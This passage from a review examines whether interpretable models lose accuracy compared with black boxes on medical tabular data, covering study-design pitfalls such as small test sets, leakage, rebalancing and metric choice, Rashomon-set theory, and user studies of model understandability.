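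The pattern is plausible, but four datasets, only one of them clearly non-linear, cannot establish a cut-off. The numbers are also inconsistent. If the linear support vector machine was about as accurate as logistic regression on heart disease, a score of 0.82 implies that the curved support vector machine was 99% accurate, far above the best model in the study. A widely shared heart disease file also has 1,025 rows but contains only about 300 different patients. If that was the file used, copies of the same patient ended up in both training and test data, which favours flexible models. Mohammad also reports significant differences on the fraud data, with p-values as low as 0.01, but the test used cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with only three pairs of scores.

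So we can predict the gap only roughly, not as a specific figure such as 0.01 or 0.05. Logistic regression will probably lose some accuracy on a table with raw codes, strongly curved effects and tens of thousands of cases. It will probably lose little on a few hundred patients with well-chosen clinical features, unless the competitor is a foundation model.

The dataset properties that best predict the gap save less work than they seem to. An analyst calculates a linearity score by fitting a linear model and a flexible one to the data and comparing their accuracy, which is already a crude measurement of the gap. Fitting an EBM and boosted trees as well takes only a few more minutes on most hospital datasets and measures the gap directly. On a dataset as small as the lung cancer data, though, even the direct measurement can change by 0.05 from one random split to the next.

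## How can the design of a study create or hide a gap?

A measured gap can change with the luck of a random split, but also with how many patients researchers test on, how many models they try, how carefully they tune each one and which score they report. Some of these choices only add noise, while others favour one kind of model.

### Small test sets

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and radiographic factors associated with surgical approach selection*, predicted whether surgeons replacing a hip would reach the joint from the front or from behind. They had records of 98 patients from two hospitals, with features such as age, osteoporosis and the shape of the thigh bone on X-rays. They trained three models on 78 patients and tested them on the other 20. In the table, precision is the share of operations predicted to be from the front that actually were. Recall is the share of all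 operations from the front that the model correctly predicted.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC, test set | AUC, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.865 | 0.920 |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.949 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.958 | 0.956 |

The 0.15 gap in accuracy between the forest and logistic regression comes from just three of the 20 test patients. The reported figures fit only a split of eight operations from the front and 12 from behind. Every model correctly identified six of the eight operations from the front. Of the 12 from behind, the forest misclassified none, XGBoost two and logistic regression three.

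The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 53% to 89% for a model that is right on 15 of 20 patients, and 70% to 97% for one that is right on 18. Because both models were tested on the same patients, a more sensitive test counts only the patients on whom exactly one model was right. In the case most favourable to the forest, there were only three such patients, and the forest was right on all of them. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these patients would be equally likely to favour either model, and all three would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

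Cross-validation, which uses more patients, shrinks the forest's lead in AUC from 0.093 to 0.036, which is still within the noise. Li and colleagues report cross-validated AUCs of 0.897, 0.923 and 0.949 for XGBoost, depending on how they ran the procedure, and scores on single folds ranged from 0.747 to 1.000.

A small test set does not in itself favour either kind of model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging studies of medical prediction models, calls this problem imprecision and distinguishes it from bias, which is systematic error. But if researchers are keener to publish a 15-point win for machine learning than a 15-point loss, the published small studies will favour black boxes.

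A rough formula shows how many test patients a study needs. If exactly one of the two models is right for a share d of patients, and the gap in accuracy is g, the 95% margin around the gap is

1.96 × √(d − g²) / √n

If two models differ in accuracy by two percentage points, and exactly one of them is right for 10% of patients, the test set needs more than about 960 patients before the 95% margin of error is smaller than the difference.

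### Picking the winner on the test set

A study can create a gap by testing more models of one kind than the other and comparing the best score from each group. Suppose a team tests six black boxes and three transparent models on 200 patients, and every model has a true accuracy of 0.80. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of six scores will by chance be on average 1.27 standard errors above the true accuracy, and the best of three will be 0.85 standard errors above it. On average, the team would report 0.836 for the best black box and 0.824 for the best transparent model, a gap of 0.012.

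All nine models are tested on the same 200 patients, so their errors are correlated. An easy test set raises all nine scores, and only the luck that differs between models creates a false gap. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the false gap is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors, or about 0.008 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.004 for ρ = 0.9.

Sharing patients does not, however, change how often a black box comes first. If all nine models are equally good and their scores equally correlated, each has one chance in nine of winning, so one of the six black boxes wins two times out of three. This affects the 2022 comparison on 90 datasets, in which researchers picked the best transparent model and the best black box by their test scores. Each dataset had three transparent models and between three and six black boxes, because very large trees, rule sets and regressions were counted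 as black boxes. Leaving ties aside, the black boxes would have won between 50% and 67% of the time if all the models were equally good. The actual figure was 69%, so the count of wins is weaker evidence than it looks. The study's ranking of individual models is more convincing, because a larger group has no advantage there, and each black box ranked significantly above each transparent model.

The remedy is to choose the models before looking at the test set. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, recommend nested resampling whenever researchers tune or select models. An outer loop sets aside some patients for testing. An inner loop divides the remaining patients again and uses only them to choose the settings and the best model in each group of models.

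### Unequal effort

TabArena's ratings show how much the result depends on which models are tuned. The table uses the ratings that Erickson and colleagues published in 2025 for all 51 datasets, including those with numerical outcomes. "Tuned" here means tuned and ensembled.

| Black box | EBM | Expected winner |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default (1000) | Tuned (1292) | EBM, 84% of the time |
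| Random forest, tuned (1201) | Default (1202) | Neither |
| LightGBM, default (1206) | Tuned (1292) | EBM, 62% |
| LightGBM, default (1206) | Default (1202) | Neither |
| LightGBM, tuned (1532) | Tuned (1292) | LightGBM, 80% |
| LightGBM, tuned (1532) | Default (1202) | LightGBM, 87% |

An author could report that the EBM usually wins, usually loses or ties, all using the same software and datasets. Ensembling also changes the order among black boxes. The neural network RealMLP came first with a rating of 1569 when tuned and ensembled, but with tuning alone it had 1349, below an untuned CatBoost (1432).

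The tuning method can also affect the gap. Erickson and colleagues found that choosing settings on a single held-out set, instead of by cross-validation, made every model look worse than it could be. It also biased the ranking towards models that already average many versions internally. This should favour a forest over a single tree.

In medical studies, logistic regression is usually the model developed with less care. Only seven of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed checked for curved effects. Li and colleagues describe a search for good settings only for XGBoost. They also left measurements such as age and bone angle on their original scales because trees do not need rescaling. Logistic regression does need it when there is a penalty on its weights, and the software they used applies one by default, so leaving the data unscaled may have lowered the regression's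 accuracy.

A study can instead hide a gap by testing a black box without tuning it or giving it detailed inputs. For example, CORELS tied with random forests on the recidivism data when the forests were untuned and had age in only a few bands.

### One set of predictions, four winners

Even a well-tuned comparison can name different winners depending on the score. Take 100 invented patients, 20 of whom died, and four models that sort them into groups by predicted risk:

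| Model | Predicted risk (patients, deaths) | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 80% (10, 9); 20% (90, 11) | **88%** | 0.60 | 0.72 | 26 |
| Rule list | 70% (26, 15); 30% (74, 5) | 84% | **0.65** | 0.81 | 40 |
| Random forest | 45% (20, 13); 30% (30, 6); 20% (50, 1) | 80% | 0 | **0.87** | 28 |
| Points score | 40% (20, 8); 20% (40, 8); 10% (40, 4) | 80% | 0 | 0.68 | **20** |

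The tree is the most accurate because it makes only one false alarm. The rule list has the best F1 because it finds 15 of the 20 deaths. The forest is best at ranking patients by risk, but it gives nobody a risk above 50%, so at that cut-off it finds no deaths and its F1 is zero. The points score is worst at ranking patients, but its predicted risks exactly match the observed death rate in every group.

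Lowering the forest's cut-off to 40% would raise its accuracy to 86% and its F1 to 0.65, both level with the rule list, without changing the model. A gap in accuracy or F1 may therefore come from the choice of cut-offs. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, so the rule list's AUC would be no lower for predicting twice as many deaths as occurred.

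*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 performance measures by two criteria. A measure's expected value should be best when a model predicts the correct probabilities, and the measure should either describe purely statistical performance or properly account for the consequences of different errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. This is a problem for the evidence on interpretable models, because both the 90-dataset comparison and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* relied heavily on F1.

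### Rebalancing the data

When few patients have the outcome, many researchers rebalance the training data. They duplicate patients from the rarer class (oversampling), discard patients from the more common one (undersampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial patients by blending similar real ones. If a share π of patients has the outcome, making the classes equal in size multiplies the odds of the outcome by (1 − π)/π. At an outcome rate of 5%, that factor is 19. A model that fits the balanced data exactly then predicts a risk of 16% for a patient whose true risk is 1%, and 83% for a patient whose true risk is 20%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the error does not affect the AUC.

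The effect on real data is similar. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The developers of several published models were invited to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. The models ranged from logistic regression to boosted trees and TabPFN. No rebalancing method systematically improved the AUC, and SMOTE lowered it by about 0.01. Brier scores got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, when 5% of patients have the outcome, predicting a 5% risk for everyone gives a Brier score of only 0.048.

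Rebalancing for only one model can therefore create a gap in either direction. The rebalanced model flags more patients at a 50% cut-off, which often raises its F1, but its predicted risks are too high. These overestimated risks counted against XGBoost in the Ugandan HIV study. Lowering the cut-off instead would find the extra cases without distorting the risks.

Researchers disagree about how easily they can repair the damage that resampling does to calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. SMOTE did little harm to calibration, but undersampling did a great deal when one class was 70 times as common as the other. Applying a standard correction to the predicted risks afterwards removed most of the error and lowered AUC by only 0.002. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarizes simulations in which such a correction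 did not always work. The same review covers 71 empirical studies of SMOTE, none of which reports a measure of calibration, so their readers could not have noticed the problem.

### Leakage

Leakage means that a model learns from information it would not have in real use. For example, the test patients may also appear in the training data, or a feature may record a treatment that doctors start only after the diagnosis.

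Leakage tends to favour flexible models because they can exploit it more. Suppose a fifth of the test patients have an exact copy in the training data. A black box that is correct for 80% of new patients might memorize the copies and get them all right, raising its measured accuracy to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%. A points score with ten whole-number weights that is also correct for 80% of new patients cannot memorize the copies, so its measured accuracy stays at 80%. The test would show a four-point gap that would not exist for new patients in a hospital.

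SMOTE can cause a subtler version of this problem. If researchers create the artificial patients before they split the data, some will blend a training patient with a test patient. Li and colleagues avoided this by setting the 20 test patients aside first. But if they rebalanced the other 78 before dividing them into folds for cross-validation, information would have leaked between the folds. That might explain why they report cross-validated AUCs of both 0.949 and 0.897 for XGBoost.

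The clearest case of leakage creating a gap comes from political science, where researchers who predict civil wars had come to believe that complex models vastly outperform logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, tried to reproduce the papers that claimed this. Every paper's results failed to reproduce because of leakage, and after correction the complex models did not do substantively better than decades-old regressions. The errors could be found only by checking the code and data.

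Kapoor and Narayanan also collected surveys of errors from 17 fields. The errors affected 329 papers, including 48 of the 71 clinical studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review. Not every error favours black boxes, but leakage may explain why that review found a lead for machine learning only in the comparisons at high risk of bias.

### Random splits and local signals

A random split can overstate how accurate a model will be at a new hospital, even when no patient appears twice. Suppose 5% of patients die at one hospital and 15% at another, mainly because the second admits sicker people. A model that can identify a patient's hospital gains accuracy on a random split, because both hospitals appear in the training and test data. At a third hospital, the patterns that distinguish the first two are useless or misleading. Deleting the hospital-name column may not help, because a forest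 can often infer the hospital from a combination of other columns, such as which tests doctors ordered and how the laboratory rounded the results.

The hip-surgery study could have this problem. Two surgeons performed all the operations, and the outcome to be predicted was the surgeon's choice of approach. Li and colleagues removed the columns that identified the surgeon and the hospital. But if the two surgeons preferred different approaches, any measurement that differed between their hospitals would still help predict the choice. The models would then have partly learned to identify the surgeon, which would have raised their scores under the random split.

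Time has the same effect. A random split puts patients from before and after a change in treatment into both halves of the data, but a hospital uses its model on later patients than those it was trained on. Erickson and colleagues found 119 datasets that met all their other criteria for TabArena, but a random split was inappropriate for 68 of them, usually because the data had an order in time or came in groups. Earlier benchmarks had split many such datasets at random. TabArena excluded the 68, so its ratings do not measure how well models perform at a new hospital or in a later year.

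### Do transparent models transfer better?

Random splits may hide an advantage of transparent models. Such models have less capacity to learn local quirks, and a doctor who reads one may notice and remove a term that reflects local practice, like the asthma pattern in pneumonia.

The direct evidence is limited and mixed. The GAM with pairwise interactions matched boosted trees on the following year's readmissions, and foundation models did relatively worse on the grouped tasks in BeyondArena. But in the Ugandan study, the forest held up better than the elastic net on later records and at the hardest unseen centre. Machine learning also did better, though not significantly, in external tests of predicting leaks after stomach cancer surgery.

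A hospital has no good reason to assume that a transparent model will transfer better than an opaque one. Someone has to recognize a local signal before removing it, and that is hard when the signal is spread over several features that look harmless, even in a model with ten terms.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Two sets of guidelines cover most of these faults. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a medical prediction model should report, including how the researchers tuned each model and compared different models. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions for judging the work itself, 16 about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it.

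Neither is designed specifically for comparisons. Moons and colleagues advise rating each model separately, and they point out that a sound test can follow poor development. A study could thus measure the performance of a careless logistic regression and a carefully tuned forest without bias, and still give a misleading answer about the accuracy gap. None of the 34 questions asks whether both models received equal effort. A team that wants to measure the gap could combine the guidelines with a few extra steps:

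1. Before fitting anything, choose the main measure and the smallest gap that would change the decision, and check that the test set is large enough to detect it.
2. Split the data the way the hospital will use the model. If it will run in other hospitals, leave out one hospital at a time. If it will run next year, test on the latest year. Keep all records of one patient on the same side of the split.
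3. Include strong candidates of both kinds, such as an EBM, a logistic regression with curved terms and an optimized small tree or points score on one side, and boosted trees and a tabular foundation model on the other.
4. Give every candidate the same information, the preparation that suits it and a similar amount of tuning. Refit old clinical scores to the new data, or report them separately.
5. Carry out every step that learns from the data, including filling in missing values and selecting features, inside the training data only.
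6. Choose one model of each kind by cross-validation within the training data, then test those two.
7. Avoid rebalancing. If a model needs it, correct its predicted risks afterwards, and always test on patients with the natural mix of outcomes.
8. Report the AUC, a calibration plot and a measure of clinical benefit for both models, with a confidence interval for the difference on the same patients.
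9. Publish the code and, where privacy allows, the data, since leakage is often invisible in the paper.

Molnar and colleagues would then accept the complex model only if its gain is statistically significant and relevant in practice. But the models may still differ when the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. If the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.06, the complex model could be better by more than the smallest gap the team decided to care about, and the team needs more patients to rule that out.

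## Why do such different models often score alike?

Even a carefully run comparison often ends in a near tie. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the accuracy of seven kinds of model on FICO's loan data ranged only from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an additive model, but the models relied on different features. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of each applicant's credit risk, the boosted trees' error rose by 18% and logistic regression's by only 2%. Scrambling the share of available credit that applicants were using raised logistic regression's error by 23% and left the additive model's unchanged.

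Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which gives four different accounts of one murder. Rudin argues that the effect "nullifies" the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because if many different models are good, some of them are likely to be interpretable.

### Counting the good models

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest:

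Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

F is the class of models, such as all trees with at most seven leaves. L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the Rashomon set.

Take 1,000 invented patients, 250 of whom died:

| Older than 65 | Raised lactate | Low blood pressure | Patients | Deaths |
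|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 400 | 20 |
| Yes | No | No | 150 | 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 100 | 30 |
| No | No | Yes | 80 | 16 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 100 | 54 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60 | 28 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 40 | 22 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 70 | 50 |

There are 38 different rules that use at most two of the three features. The best one predicts death for older patients with raised lactate and makes 212 errors. Only one other rule is within the 1% tolerance, which allows up to 222 errors. It predicts death for patients with raised lactate and low blood pressure, and makes 216 errors. The Rashomon ratio is therefore 2/38, or 5.3%.

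A more flexible class lets the analyst choose a prediction for each of the eight groups separately, which gives 2^8 = 256 rules. The best makes 208 errors, and five rules make at most 218:

| Predict death for patients with | Features used | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raised lactate and at least one other factor | 3 | 208 |
| Age over 65 and raised lactate | 2 | 212 |
| Any two of the three factors | 3 | 212 |
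| Raised lactate and low blood pressure | 2 | 216 |
| Age over 65 and at least one other factor | 3 | 216 |

The ratio is now only 2.0%, but the set includes two-feature rules and a points score that gives one point per factor. An analyst who saw only the most accurate rule might conclude that all three features were necessary, although leaving out blood pressure lowers accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

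*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) defines the trade-off as a case where the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. If "interpretable" meant using at most two features, this example would have no trade-off at a tolerance of 1%. At 0.3% there would be a trade-off, because only the rule with 208 errors would be accurate enough, and it uses more than two features.

### Does a large set contain a simple model?

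Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved a version of Rudin's argument in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. They consider a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and the points scores among them. Their theorem assumes that every good complex model is within some distance δ of a simple model, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also assumes that a small change in a model's outputs changes its loss only slightly.

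If we pack the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model, and no two balls share one. There are therefore at least as many good simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls.

This proof depends mostly on the assumption about closeness. If every good forest had a five-question tree nearby that made almost the same predictions, a small tree could clearly score well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* defends the assumption partly by noting that a single deeper tree can reproduce any boosted model. But such a tree can have tens of thousands of leaves, so this does not help a doctor who wants a tree with seven. The assumption about loss also rules out plain accuracy as the measure, because a change in predicted risk from 49% to 51% can flip a prediction from right to wrong.

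A large set of good models also doesn't guarantee that a simple one is among them. Semenova, Rudin and Parr analyse an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 gives their guarantee a 99% chance of holding. The ratios of good models to all models that they estimated on real data were far smaller. For trees of depth seven, even the ratios they call "large" were around 10^−37 or 10^−38 percent, and a random sample would need more than 10^39 trees to have a 99% chance of including a good one. The argument can work in practice only if simple models are much better than randomly chosen complex ones, which is plausible but not something the ratio measures.

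Their experiments used 38 public datasets and five algorithms: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. When the ratio was large, all five algorithms had similar training accuracy and did about as well on new data. When it was small, the algorithms sometimes scored alike and sometimes differed widely, so a small ratio is not evidence that a problem needs a black box. A small ratio may also reflect how the researchers defined the class of models, since adding many useless models lowers the ratio without changing which models are good.

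However, both the tolerance and the differences that counted as "similar" were about five percentage points. Most of the gaps people argue about are smaller, so the experiments could not show that simple models match black boxes to within one or two points. They do support running several standard algorithms first. If the scores are close, the harder search for a simple model is probably worth the time.

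### Noise in the outcomes

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that large Rashomon sets often come from noisy outcomes, where patients with identical records can end differently. Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a rule has error L, and a careless clerk then flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ. The rule now counts as wrong if it was right and the clerk flipped the outcome, or if it was wrong and the clerk did not. Its expected error is

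(1 − L)ρ + L(1 − ρ) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

With ρ = 0.2, the expected difference between any two rules shrinks to 60% of its original size. In the example above, eight of the 256 rules would then be within 1% of the best, instead of five.

The paper's own argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. As a result, models that do well on the training data do worse on new data.
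3. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best.

The researchers tested several of these steps. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. On 14 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the permitted tree depth rose from one to seven. Flipping up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets increased the number of near-optimal trees on average. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets of near-optimal models rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds.

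The ratio compares each model only with the best in its own class, so a simple class can have a high ratio and still be inaccurate. In the example, a class containing only the rules "everyone survives" and "everyone dies" would have a ratio of 50%, although its better rule makes 250 errors. Cross-validation helps the analyst avoid choosing such a class, so the third step matters more for accuracy than the fourth.

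Medical outcomes seem to fit this account well. Whether a patient dies within a year depends on things that hospital tables rarely record, such as whether they take their medicine, who looks after them at home, and whether they catch influenza. Errors in recording the outcome add to the noise. In the example, no rule based on the three features can make fewer than 208 errors, because each group includes both patients who survived and patients who died.

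Noise in this sense depends on which columns the data includes as well as the disease. If the hospital added a column that separated the patients within a group who survived from those who died, some of the noise would become a pattern that a model could learn. The Rashomon set might then shrink, and a flexible model might gain an advantage.

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, but the 2025 essay's claim that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems – because they can't" still goes too far. Tabular foundation models now outscore both boosted trees and additive models on most of the real classification tables in TabArena, and many of those tables presumably have noisy outcomes. One possible explanation is that models in the Rashomon set score alike on the training data, but some may still predict better on new patients. Pretraining on other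 tables may help a foundation model make predictions closer to those of the better models.

Grote and Buchholz object that machine learning is most useful on unstructured data, such as images, where Rudin's argument does not apply. Their objection hardly applies to hospital tables, which are structured data.

### Listing every good tree

For small trees, researchers can now list every model in the Rashomon set instead of estimating the set's size. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to do this. It scores each tree by its training error plus a penalty for every leaf, and lists all trees whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest score. If the lowest score is 0.30 and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.33.

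TreeFARMS first runs GOSDT to find the best score, then searches again and discards only the partly built trees that cannot finish within a set margin of that score. To save memory, it stores subtrees instead of whole trees. If a yes-or-no question has 1,000 good subtrees for each answer, those 2,000 subtrees can represent up to a million trees.

The lists of near-best trees can be very long. On Monk2, a standard test dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 such trees in 46 seconds. BART, a statistical method that samples trees at random, found 488 distinct trees in that time. Random forests, CART and GOSDT, run on many resampled versions of the data, produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from BART and the resampling methods did not score well enough to be on the list. On the COMPAS data, about 10^12 trees scored within 15% of the best.

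These counts overstate the variety among the trees. A tree that splits on age and then lactate can make the same predictions as one that splits on lactate and then age, but the counts include both. A tolerance of 15% is also wide, since trees scoring 0.40 would qualify if the best score were 0.35. The whole class of possible trees is much larger than these counts. *ArborEnum* cites an estimate of 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features.

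The lists help people choose a model. On COMPAS, the number of prior offences is very important in some good trees and much less so in others. In a survey about who would accept a bar coupon, every good tree depends heavily on how often people already go to bars. A hospital could search its list for trees that avoid an expensive test, or in which a higher lactate never lowers the predicted risk. But none of the datasets in Xin and colleagues' main experiments was medical, so lists from hospital data may be shorter or longer.

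Recent algorithms make the search more practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order, starting with the best, so an analyst can stop after the first thousand. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) uses a faster approximate method to choose which branches to explore, and returns an estimate of the set. ArborEnum works directly with continuous measurements, whereas earlier methods required the analyst to reduce them to yes-or-no features first. Its exact version can handle many datasets, and on harder ones its approximate versions find nearly all the good trees, with a median speedup of 270 times.

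### Restricting the class can raise or lower error

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave interpretability undefined and treat it as a restriction on the class of models an algorithm can choose from. They divide a model's error on new cases into the lowest error the class allows (the approximation error) and the extra error from learning on limited data (the estimation error). The restriction can reduce the estimation error but never the approximation error, so it may raise accuracy on a small dataset and lower it on a large one. Studies that report a trade-off and studies that report none can therefore both be correct.

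Restricting the model class can exclude the most accurate models and also increase estimation error. The theoretical upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to C/m if the class contains an almost perfect model and to √(C/m) if it does not, where C measures how flexible the class is and m is the number of training cases. With 1,000 cases, C/m is 0.05 for a flexible class with C = 50 that contains an almost perfect model, while √(C/m) is 0.10 for a restricted class with C = 10 that does not. This fits Rudin's distinction between noisy and noise-free problems, because only a problem with little noise can have an almost perfect model.

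Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case in which a readable model exists but is hard to find. Suppose a perfect rule predicts illness for anyone who meets at least one of three descriptions, such as "diabetic, over 65 and not taking insulin". A doctor could easily read that rule, but no algorithm can reliably find rules of this form in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. A fast algorithm can find a different rule that fits the same data, built from conditions of the form "u or v or w". With 20 features there are 64,000 such conditions, so this rule may be too long to read. Learning it may also take far more training data.

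The result concerns the worst case, and real tables are often easier. On FICO's loan data, GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with an accuracy of about 72%. But even if a theorem shows that a good simple model exists, a hospital can't use it unless its software can find it.

### Ties that hide differences

A tolerance of 1% can hide a medically important difference. If ten of 1,000 patients have a rare complication and all ten die, a model that wrongly predicts they will survive loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Xin and colleagues found a similar problem on one real dataset, where the tree with the best penalized accuracy had no splits and gave everyone the same prediction. A tree with six leaves had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for each of the two classes.

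Analysts can partly avoid this by searching the list with another measure. Xin and colleagues proved that if the tolerance for accuracy is wide enough, the list includes every tree that is near-optimal on balanced accuracy or F1.

Models with nearly equal scores can also disagree about individual patients. In the example, the rule based on age and lactate makes 212 errors and the rule based on lactate and blood pressure makes 216, but they give different predictions for 140 of the 1,000 patients. For 200 patients, at least two of the five good rules disagree. The choice of rule would determine which of these patients the hospital treats as high-risk, and the accuracy figures provide little basis for that choice.

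Semenova, Chen and colleagues measure this with pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ. It is 8% for the five rules. In their experiments, it tended to rise as they added noise, though it stayed about the same on two of the 12 datasets. Two models that each misclassify 2% of patients can disagree on at most 4%, while two that each misclassify 30% can disagree on up to 60%. So the noise that lets a simple model score about as well as a complex one also leaves more room for models to disagree about individual patients.

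Black boxes have this problem too, since they can belong to the same set. The disputed groups in the example have death rates of 47% to 55%, so reporting those risks would at least show how uncertain the predictions were. A hospital could also compare several good models and ask a doctor to review the patients for whom their predictions differ.

### Which claims about the trade-off does the theory support?

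The theory helps explain why the best black box does not outperform simple models on every dataset. When many models perform well and simple models closely approximate them, a simple model's accuracy can be within the set tolerance of the best model's.

This does not show whether black boxes score higher on average, which depends on how many real tabular datasets meet these conditions at a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.02. It also does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter, because the analyst chooses the tolerance before counting the good models.

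It supports the claim that a smaller model is less accurate than a larger one from the same family only when there are enough patients to keep the estimation error small.

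## Are the transparent models understandable, and what is lost accuracy worth?

Every accuracy gap reported so far is between a black box and a model that researchers have labelled interpretable, usually because of its type (any logistic regression or EBM qualifies) or its size. The comparison on 90 datasets allowed at most seven leaves, coefficients or rules, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* let its greedy trees grow six levels deep, which permits 64 leaves. Only studies with people can show whether doctors and other users understand such models.

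### Size as a stand-in for readability

Rudin considers sparsity, meaning a small number of terms, often a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, but adds that no single definition suits every field. How much a person has to read also depends on the purpose. A doctor checking one patient's prediction in a tree six levels deep answers at most six questions, but has to read up to 64 paths to check that the tree never makes a dangerous prediction. In an EBM with 40 curves, each prediction is a sum of 40 numbers, but the doctor can review the age curve without studying the other 39.

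A small tree can still mislead readers about the reason for a prediction. Suppose a tree splits on age first and lactate second, and predicts death for everyone with raised lactate, at any age. The path for a 70-year-old with raised lactate would be "over 65, raised lactate", although lactate alone determined the prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) notes that a path can contain any number of such redundant conditions, and reports that rule-based models built with well-known software have faults of this kind.

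A tree can also break one simple idea into many rules. For example, it needs a series of cut-offs to compare two creatinine values. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the same kind of boundary, y = x, and concludes that the resulting rules are no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

Readers also need to understand the features. Rossberg and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. They then took the ten most useful features in each dataset and kept the five that the volunteers understood best. The models still classified well. However, the volunteers were not the people who would use the explanations, and nobody has yet tested whether the explanations help those users.

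### Can users follow the models?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested understanding directly in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They used one dataset to predict which Portuguese school pupils would fail the final year, and another to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools for the first topic and 168 who worked in property for the second.

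Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without a SHAP diagram of the individual case. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. For every model, participants also saw which features mattered most overall. They were then asked to predict how the model would classify a particular pupil or house, and to name the model's most important feature.

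People did not do significantly better with the interpretable models on either task, and they rated those models as more confusing. They had the most trouble with the tree when they had to name the most important feature. In the housing study, 30 of the people who saw the tree chose the living area, 24 chose the size above ground and 20 chose the quality grade, whereas 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear regression chose the grade. Bell and colleagues found that many people picked the feature at the top of the tree or one at the bottom, although the instructions had told them which features mattered.

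This is good evidence that people can be shown a formula or a diagram without understanding it, but weaker evidence that a forest is as understandable as a tree. A list of important features is enough to guess that a pupil with good grades will pass, but nobody would learn from it that a model predicts a low risk of death from pneumonia for asthmatics. Someone who expects sensible predictions will guess wrong in the cases where reading the model matters most. The question about the most important feature was also confusing, because it was about the whole model but was shown with a single case.

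The accuracy gap in the study depended on the measure. On both topics, the best black box's accuracy was only 0.01 higher than the best interpretable model's. But King County's assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, and among the quarter that each model ranked highest, XGBoost was right about 85% of the time and the best interpretable model about 78%. The forest that participants saw was also right about 78% of the time, so the housing study did not find a single black box that was both more accurate and equally easy to understand.

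Other studies asked people how clear the models seemed. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* compared five common algorithms on four datasets and found that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, as users perceive it, is much less gradual than theory assumes. In a later survey, some of the same researchers showed 100 medical students how five models had reached predictions about heart disease. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating was 6 for a decision tree, 5 for a random forest, 4 for a linear regression, 3.5 for a support vector machine and 2 for a neural network. Linear regression, a standard readable model, ranked below the random forest, a black box. The forest may have rated highly because the students did not see all 100 of its trees.

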